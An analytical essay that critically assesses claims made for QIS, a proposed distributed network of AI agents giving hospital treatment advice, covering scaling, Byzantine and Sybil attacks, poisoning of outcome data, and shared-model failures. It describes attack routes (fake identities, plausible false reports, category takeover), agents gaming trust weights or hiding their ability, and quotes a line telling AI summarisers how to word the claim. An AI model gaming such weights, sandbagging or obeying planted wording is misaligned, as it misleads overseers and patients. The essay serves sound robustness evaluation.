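With a million agents, each one would read about half a gigabyte per round, and the whole network would read a trillion packets. The total work grows with the square of the number of agents, as does the number of pairs.

Trevethan's answer is that agents read only the packets in their own category. The specification estimates that each query then takes about √*N* work, which is more than logarithmic. If each of a million agents reads 1,000 packets, the network uses at most a billion of the roughly 500 billion possible pairs, and the number of pairs in use grows as *N* to the power 1.5. Elsewhere, the specification states that relevant pairs grow quadratically too. The network could use a quadratically growing number of pairs only if each agent's reading grew in proportion to *N*,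 which is incompatible with √*N* work per query. One of the specification's own illustrations shows this proportional growth: a broad query finds 31,847 matches among 100,000 patients and 3,184,729 among ten million.

None of this would matter much if the system gave better advice, so a measurable prediction should be about the quality of advice. According to the specification, recommendations should be 72% accurate with 1,000 patients, 89% with 10,000 and 94% with 100,000. The number of pairs grows about a hundredfold at each step, while accuracy rises by 17 points and then 5, which is an ordinary pattern of diminishing returns. Trevethan, the inventor, models accuracy as growing with the logarithm of the number of earlier queries, so "quadratic intelligence" doesn't describe accuracy even in that account.

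A version of the claim that the health ministry could use might be "If the network grows from 100 hospitals to 1,000, deaths within 90 days among pneumonia patients will fall by at least 5%." If the vendor won't put any numbers in it, the ministry can't yet check the claim.

### Compared with what?

The obvious baseline for QIS is a central database that holds the same outcomes. Trevethan acknowledges that this database has exactly the same number of pairs, and Rory says the scaling would work with "even a spreadsheet", so the pair count can't be a reason to prefer a distributed system.

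There may be other reasons to use a distributed network. It has no single database that can fail or leak, and hospitals might join it even if the law or their patients would stop them from pooling records. Each of these claims needs its own test. If the agents are language models, the system also needs to be compared with a baseline that uses the same amount of computing power, since running a thousand language models takes a lot of it.

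Privacy needs closer examination than the documents provide. Trevethan relies on cryptographic hashes, which turn data into a code that nobody can reverse. This protects the data only if nobody can guess it. The specification gives an estimate of 50 to 100 combinations of disease, stage and mutations, so an attacker could hash them all in less than a second and see which code matches. Matched agents then exchange age, test results, treatment history and outcomes. In the specification's example of a rare cancer, the narrowest category contains three patients worldwide, so removing their names would do little to hide them. Trevethan lists stronger protections, such as refusing to share data when a category is too small, but makes them optional.

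### A description that changes

According to the main QIS post, its method for finding the best experts requires no "reputation layer or routing weight mechanism". But the same post later explains that a malicious agent "gets trust-scored down", so its packets carry less weight and travel less widely. The post ends with a question about how the network's "weight-by-outcomes mechanism" would respond if some agents became much more capable.

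The other posts don't settle the matter. In *QIS Under Adversarial Conditions*, Rory gives every agent an "accuracy vector", a running record of how often other agents have confirmed its results, and says that agents with good records gain routing weight. In *Byzantine Fault Tolerance Without Consensus*, packets collect in a shared bucket, and reputation is optional.

The wording matters because the two designs fail in different ways. If the system uses weights, agents can game them, and whoever can edit them has power over the network, as Eurisko's rule H59 had over its own score. Without weights, a fake packet counts as much as a real one. An assessor who accepts a description that switches between the two designs will credit the system with the strengths of both. The vendor should have to commit to one design in writing before anyone evaluates the system.

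The post also contradicts itself about whether the routing layer optimises, which matters for safety. It first says that the layer "doesn't optimize anything" because it only matches similar problems, but a few paragraphs later it says that the layer "learns what produces good outcomes". A layer that learns which packets lead to good outcomes, and favours those packets, is doing some optimisation.

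### Where the 33% comes from

The post also says that QIS keeps working with up to 33% malicious members. That number is familiar from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which is about how computers can agree when some of them send conflicting information. The paper illustrates the problem with generals who surround a city, communicate by messenger, and may include traitors, which is why computer scientists call such arbitrary failures Byzantine faults.

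A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and one of these three generals is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the order was "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. Lieutenant 1 has to obey if the commander is loyal, so the only safe rule is to do whatever the commander said. Lieutenant 2 must follow the same rule. A treacherous commander can then make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat, so no method works for three generals with one traitor.

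Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order they received, then follows the majority of the three versions, so one liar can't make the honest ones disagree.

The general result follows from the case of three. Suppose a method could protect a group of 3*f* generals against *f* traitors. Three generals could then each act out the parts of a third of that group, and the method would protect them against one traitor, which is impossible. So *n* members can withstand *f* traitors only if:

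*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

With 1,000 members, *f* can be at most 333, which gives the familiar 33%.

#### A limit, not a guarantee

The inequality sets a limit that no method can beat under these conditions, but not every network reaches it. A group reaches the limit by running a suitable method, in which members relay each other's messages over several rounds. Rory insists that QIS has no voting rounds, no quorum and no communication between agents about the result. If that's right, the theorem doesn't support the 33% figure.

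Whether agreement is possible also depends on the conditions. Lamport and colleagues show that it is possible with any number of traitors if members can sign messages that nobody can forge. They also warn that informal reasoning is unusually likely to lead to errors in this area, and report having seen "equally plausible 'proofs' of invalid results".

Trevethan's specification reports a simulation instead of a proof, and the simulation used 30% attackers instead of 33%. Of the 100,000 simulated agents, 30,000 sent random data, data about the wrong disease, inflated outcomes or coordinated votes for a bad treatment. The system filtered out impossible values, mismatched patients and outliers, then took the median of what was left, and no attacker got through.

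That is a real test but an easy one, because about half of the attacks used impossible values and failed the first check. A competent attacker would send plausible values. Suppose honest scores for a treatment follow a bell curve centred on 5 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and 30% of all reports come from attackers who give it a 9. The median of all reports then falls at the 71st percentile of the honest scores, which is about 6.1. The treatment would now rank above a better one with an honest median of 6.

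Attackers could also gain a majority with far less than 30% of the network, because a query consults only the agents in one category. In Trevethan's example, that category has 1,834 agents out of a million, so an attacker with 1,835 agents in it would outnumber them while making up less than 0.2% of the network. For a rare cancer with 17 patients worldwide, an attacker would need only 18 agents.

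The theorem also assumes that the number of faulty members stays below the bound. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that in practice the share of faulty members can grow as agents infect one another or when a supplier is compromised. One bad update from the hospital vendor could take the network from no faulty agents to a thousand.

#### Fake members

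Lamport and colleagues assume that whoever receives a message knows who sent it, which is hard to guarantee on an open network. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, an attacker can practically always pose as several members at once.

An agent could limit fake identities, but not eliminate them, by making all newcomers solve a hard puzzle at the same time, since one computer can't solve a hundred at once. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can still pass as ten members. If the puzzles aren't simultaneous, one computer can solve them one after another and pass as any number. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't help for long, because once enough fakes have joined, they can vouch for as many others as they like.

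Douceur concludes that if a system tolerates a fraction φ of false identities, and each attacker has *g* of them, it tolerates only a fraction φ/*g* of real attackers. With a third and ten identities each, that is about 3%. (The exact figure is closer to 5%, because the fakes also enlarge the total. Among 1,000 real members, 48 attackers with ten identities each are enough to break the bound.)

Rory answers that identities are easy to create but a confirmed track record is not, since other members have to confirm an agent's results. But fake members can confirm each other's results, which is the vouching problem again. According to the post, the rest of the network would be able to see this, but it doesn't explain who would look or what they would do about it.

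Another post argues that poisoning a bucket of cancer outcomes would take 8,701 fake records to outweigh 8,700 real ones, and that forging them would cost more than treating 8,701 patients, but it gives no prices. At 512 bytes each, the fake records come to about 4.5 megabytes, which a program can write in seconds.

The 8,701 is also wrong. The bucket holds 10,000 patients, of whom 8,700 did well on treatment A, 900 did well on treatment B, and 400 had mixed results on C. Those numbers add up to 10,000, so everyone on A and everyone on B did well, and A wins only because more people took it. Counting successes therefore favours the more popular treatment, as in the earlier calculation about popular reports. Comparing success rates would be more sensible, but a small group's rate is easy to distort. If 70% of A's patients and 60% of B's 900 had done well, an attacker would need only about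 300 fake successes to put B ahead.

Trevethan's preferred defence, which is to admit only members whose identity somebody has checked, is much better than this argument. It would be easy for the hospital network, because a health ministry already has a register of hospitals. But the register is a central authority, and a vendor who relies on it should stop saying that the system doesn't need one.

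#### Honest members can agree on something false

Even if every member is genuine and nobody lies, the theorem guarantees only that loyal members will act alike and will follow a loyal commander's order. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from causing a bad plan, but they remark that "bad plan" is hard to define and don't try to define it. A thousand honest hospitals would satisfy the theorem's conditions even if they agreed on a drug that makes people die at home.

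*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) works out what this means for AI agents that vote on whether an action is acceptable. It proves that no rule based only on counting votes can guarantee a correct decision unless something limits how often members make the same mistake. The reason is that any set of votes the rule accepts could have come from agents who were right or from agents who were all wrong in the same way, and the rule would accept it in both cases.

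There is also a proven lower limit on the rate of bad decisions when the voters are copies of one model. If a flaw makes every copy approve the same bad action 2% of the time, and the copies have enough votes between them to pass it, bad decisions will get through at least 2% of the time, no matter how many copies are added.

If *f* members are malicious and up to *e* honest ones may make the same mistake, a bad action can collect *f* + *e* votes, so the threshold must be higher than that. With 100 malicious hospitals out of 1,000 and a threshold of 667, the network is safe as long as no more than 566 honest hospitals make the same mistake. That is hard to rely on if the 900 honest hospitals all run the same model, because a single flaw in it could mislead them all at once.

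He and Yu list several things that can supply what counting votes lacks, including a trusted checker and independent evidence. QIS does have independent evidence in the form of measured patient outcomes, which, unlike a plain vote, tie the network to something outside the agents' opinions. The value of this evidence depends on what QIS measures and whether the reports are genuine.

#### What happens when language models try

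Theorems about agreement assume that loyal members follow the method correctly. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement just by talking. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents each started with a number between 0 and 50 and had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had a stake in which number was chosen.

With no malicious agents present, the agents succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. Qwen3-14B succeeded 67.4% of the time and Qwen3-8B 15.8%. Just mentioning that malicious agents might exist lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

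A further test added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones. Even one malicious agent sharply reduced the success rate. The malicious agents did this mostly by preventing agreement, and rarely led the group to a false agreement.

So a group of language models doesn't automatically achieve the theoretical tolerance. An engineer who wants it should write the voting in ordinary code and use the models only to supply opinions. The models tested here were small, and stronger ones may well do better. The evidence is also limited because the malicious agents all had the same instructions and each setting with malicious agents had only 25 runs. How much the failures matter depends on what happens when a group can't decide. A hospital network can usually stay with last month's treatment safely, but not when it has to respond to an outbreak.

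### "No central optimiser to hack"

According to the main post, a powerful optimiser finds unexpected ways to raise its score, and QIS should suffer less from Goodhart's law because a QIS network doesn't contain one.

Testing this means asking what the feedback selects. In QIS, packets gain influence when the network's measure shows that the outcomes they predicted came true. An attacker, or an agent whose behaviour has drifted for the worse, can therefore gain influence by distorting the measure, the reports of it, or the definition of a similar patient. Rory says that domain experts write that definition, and Trevethan would let only accredited institutions supply the templates for urgent conditions. Whoever controls a template decides which patients everybody's agents learn from. This arrangement is reasonable for a medical system, but it also creates a central point that somebody could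 hack.

Rory deserves credit for raising the most important objection in the post itself, which is that QIS doesn't solve alignment. Somebody has to choose what to measure, and if they choose readmission rates when they care about health, the network will follow readmission rates. Rory also asks whether agents could learn to send packets that travel widely without helping anyone, and whether capable agents might gain by hiding their ability, and rightly treats these as open research problems.

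The post replies that choosing a measure for one disease is easier than writing down human values in general. That is true, but it's an argument for narrow tasks, since a central model that only recommends pneumonia treatments has the same advantage.

The post's claim that one bad agent does limited damage is better supported, since the agent controls only its own packets and decisions. The argument holds for faults that agents have independently, but not for faults that copies of one model share.

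### Could the test have failed?

Rory backs up the claims about malicious agents with a short program. Five honest agents and one malicious agent submit results for 50 rounds. By the end, the honest agents have a large routing weight and the malicious one has none.

The program's outcome was fixed in advance, because one line marks every result from the malicious agent as unconfirmed and another marks every honest result as confirmed. This assumes that the network can recognise a lie, which was the question. The sample output also conflicts with the code, since it shows honest agents starting with a weight of 0, whereas the code would record 1 after the first round.

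One of the specification's validation results has the same weakness. The measured number of pairs is reported to match the formula exactly at every network size, but any program that counts pairs correctly would produce that match.

A few changes would turn the demonstration into a real experiment. The malicious agents could confirm each other's results, or an agent could behave well for 50 rounds and then start to lie. In Rory's code, an agent's weight falls by 5% in each round without new confirmations, so the liar would keep at least half of its influence for 13 rounds, which is more than a year if rounds are monthly.

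Some of the publicity also presents the claim as beyond question. Rory tells AI systems that summarise QIS not to write that its rejection of attackers is "claimed", because "That is the math." If poisoned data drives members away from a bucket, the post counts this as the system correcting itself. If success and failure both count as support, no experiment can test the claim. An assessor should examine claims worded this way more closely.

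Trevethan asks mathematicians to find errors in the proof and engineers to test the scaling in their own simulations, and the FAQ offers researchers free use of the protocol. These documents report no results from anyone who has done so. Their only evidence is the inventor's simulations, which use artificial patients. A convincing test would let an outside team control 5% of the members of a realistic network and try to change its recommendations, without telling the designers what method the team would use.

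### A proposal without an algorithm

The description of QIS at least covers what its agents do, so people can find mistakes in it. The proposal in Williams's *Why Linear AI Safety Hits a Wall* is harder to examine. Williams argues that oversight grows in proportion to the number of auditors, while the number of ways AI systems can interact grows much faster, so ordinary oversight must eventually fall behind. Williams proposes "decentralized collective intelligence", in which many people and AI systems share the work of oversight through a common representation of meaning. Each new participant would then add more than the one before, and problem-solving ability could grow exponentially.

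A commenter replied that the topic was interesting but that it was impossible to tell whether there was anything new beneath the marketing. They asked for mathematics and a summary in 10, 50 or 200 words. After Williams replied at length, the commenter had Claude list what was missing: the algorithm in pseudocode, numerical predictions about how ability grows with size, experiments to test them, and conditions under which Williams would accept being wrong.

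Williams objected that such demands can shut out new ideas. A proposal that draws on several fields may not fit into a forum comment, and a community that only listens to arguments in its preferred form may never hear the one it needs. The post describes a trap in which nobody will fund a large trial without evidence that only a large trial can provide. Williams also mentioned simulations in papers under review and offered to send the algorithm privately.

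There is some reason not to require a finished proof of every new idea. Drexler's report on AI services and Critch's stories about companies contained no experiments, but both turned out to be useful, and that requirement would have excluded both.

The questions on the list were about what Williams expects to happen, which people can describe without a proof and before they have any results. Sending an algorithm by private message also doesn't help anyone else who reads the exchange. The commenter's questions are the first and fifth steps of the procedure, and they take little work to answer, even for a very early idea.

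A small trial might be enough to start with, and Williams's post suggests small pilots. Teams of 5, 10, 20 and 40 reviewers would search a collection of AI transcripts containing 200 planted faults. Each person would have the same amount of time, and there would be more transcripts than any team could finish. Half of the teams would use Williams's shared representation and the other half would use an ordinary shared document. If the idea is right, faults found per person should rise with team size among the teams using the shared representation and stay flat or fall among the others. If both groups show the same pattern, the idea has failed at this scale, and supporters would need to say at what scale it should start to work.

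### Claims that distribution is dangerous

Warnings deserve the same treatment. Williams's own post warns that each new agent can bring "exponentially more interactions and failure modes", but gives no measurement.

This is wrong as a count of pairs, since the 1,001st agent adds 1,000 pairs. It's right as a count of possible subgroups, which doubles with each new agent, but nearly all of those subgroups will never form. The QIS headline contains the same mistake. One post presents the 499,500 pairs as opportunities and the other presents them as risks, but nobody has checked what the pairs do in either case.

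A better version of the warning would predict the number of serious failures per thousand tasks at 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, compared with single agents doing the same work. The agreement experiment gives a rough idea of what such data might look like. Failures rose from about 53% of runs with 4 agents to 67% with 16, which is a real increase but nowhere near exponential growth.

"Inherently" is usually the weakest part of a claim that distributed systems are inherently safe or inherently dangerous. An inherent danger would remain even with better models and rules, but the ethics gap that Shen and colleagues measured appeared only with some models and tasks. A danger that varies in this way calls for testing and doesn't justify a verdict on all distributed systems.

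Hyland and colleagues call groups of specialised, limited agents "an inherently safer paradigm". In their detailed argument, however, they don't claim that such systems are preferable in all circumstances, and they accept that collusion and fake identities remain problems. The right baseline for their claim is a single model with equally tight permissions. If that model is just as safe, the safety comes from the limits and has little to do with the number of agents.

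The table applies the procedure to claims that an assessor is likely to hear.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "Its intelligence grows quadratically" | Quality of results at several network sizes, next to a central database with the same data | Gains that level off, or a database that does equally well |
| "It has no central optimiser" | Who trains the agents, sets their goals and scores their results | One formula or model that changes everyone's behaviour when somebody edits it |
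| "It tolerates 33% malicious members" | Attacks by an outside team that may fake identities and concentrate on one category | A smaller share of real attackers changes a recommendation |
| "The feedback corrects mistakes" | An important outcome that the feedback doesn't use | The feedback score improves while that outcome gets worse |
| "A thousand agents agreed, so it's right" | How often the agents are wrong together, on cases with known answers | Most agents share the same errors |
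| "Every agent passed its safety test" | Tests of the connected group at several sizes | The group does harm that its members don't do alone |
| "Distributed AI is inherently safer" | Comparison with a single model that has the same tasks, budget and permissions | The single model does no more harm |
| "Distributed AI is inherently dangerous" | The same comparison, across several designs and models | A distributed design that does no more harm than the single model |
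| "Nobody could switch it off" | A timed shutdown drill, including work that agents have passed on | Everything stops in time, and people can carry on without it |
| "The agents organised themselves" | What their owners told them, and how isolated agents behave | The owners' instructions explain the pattern |
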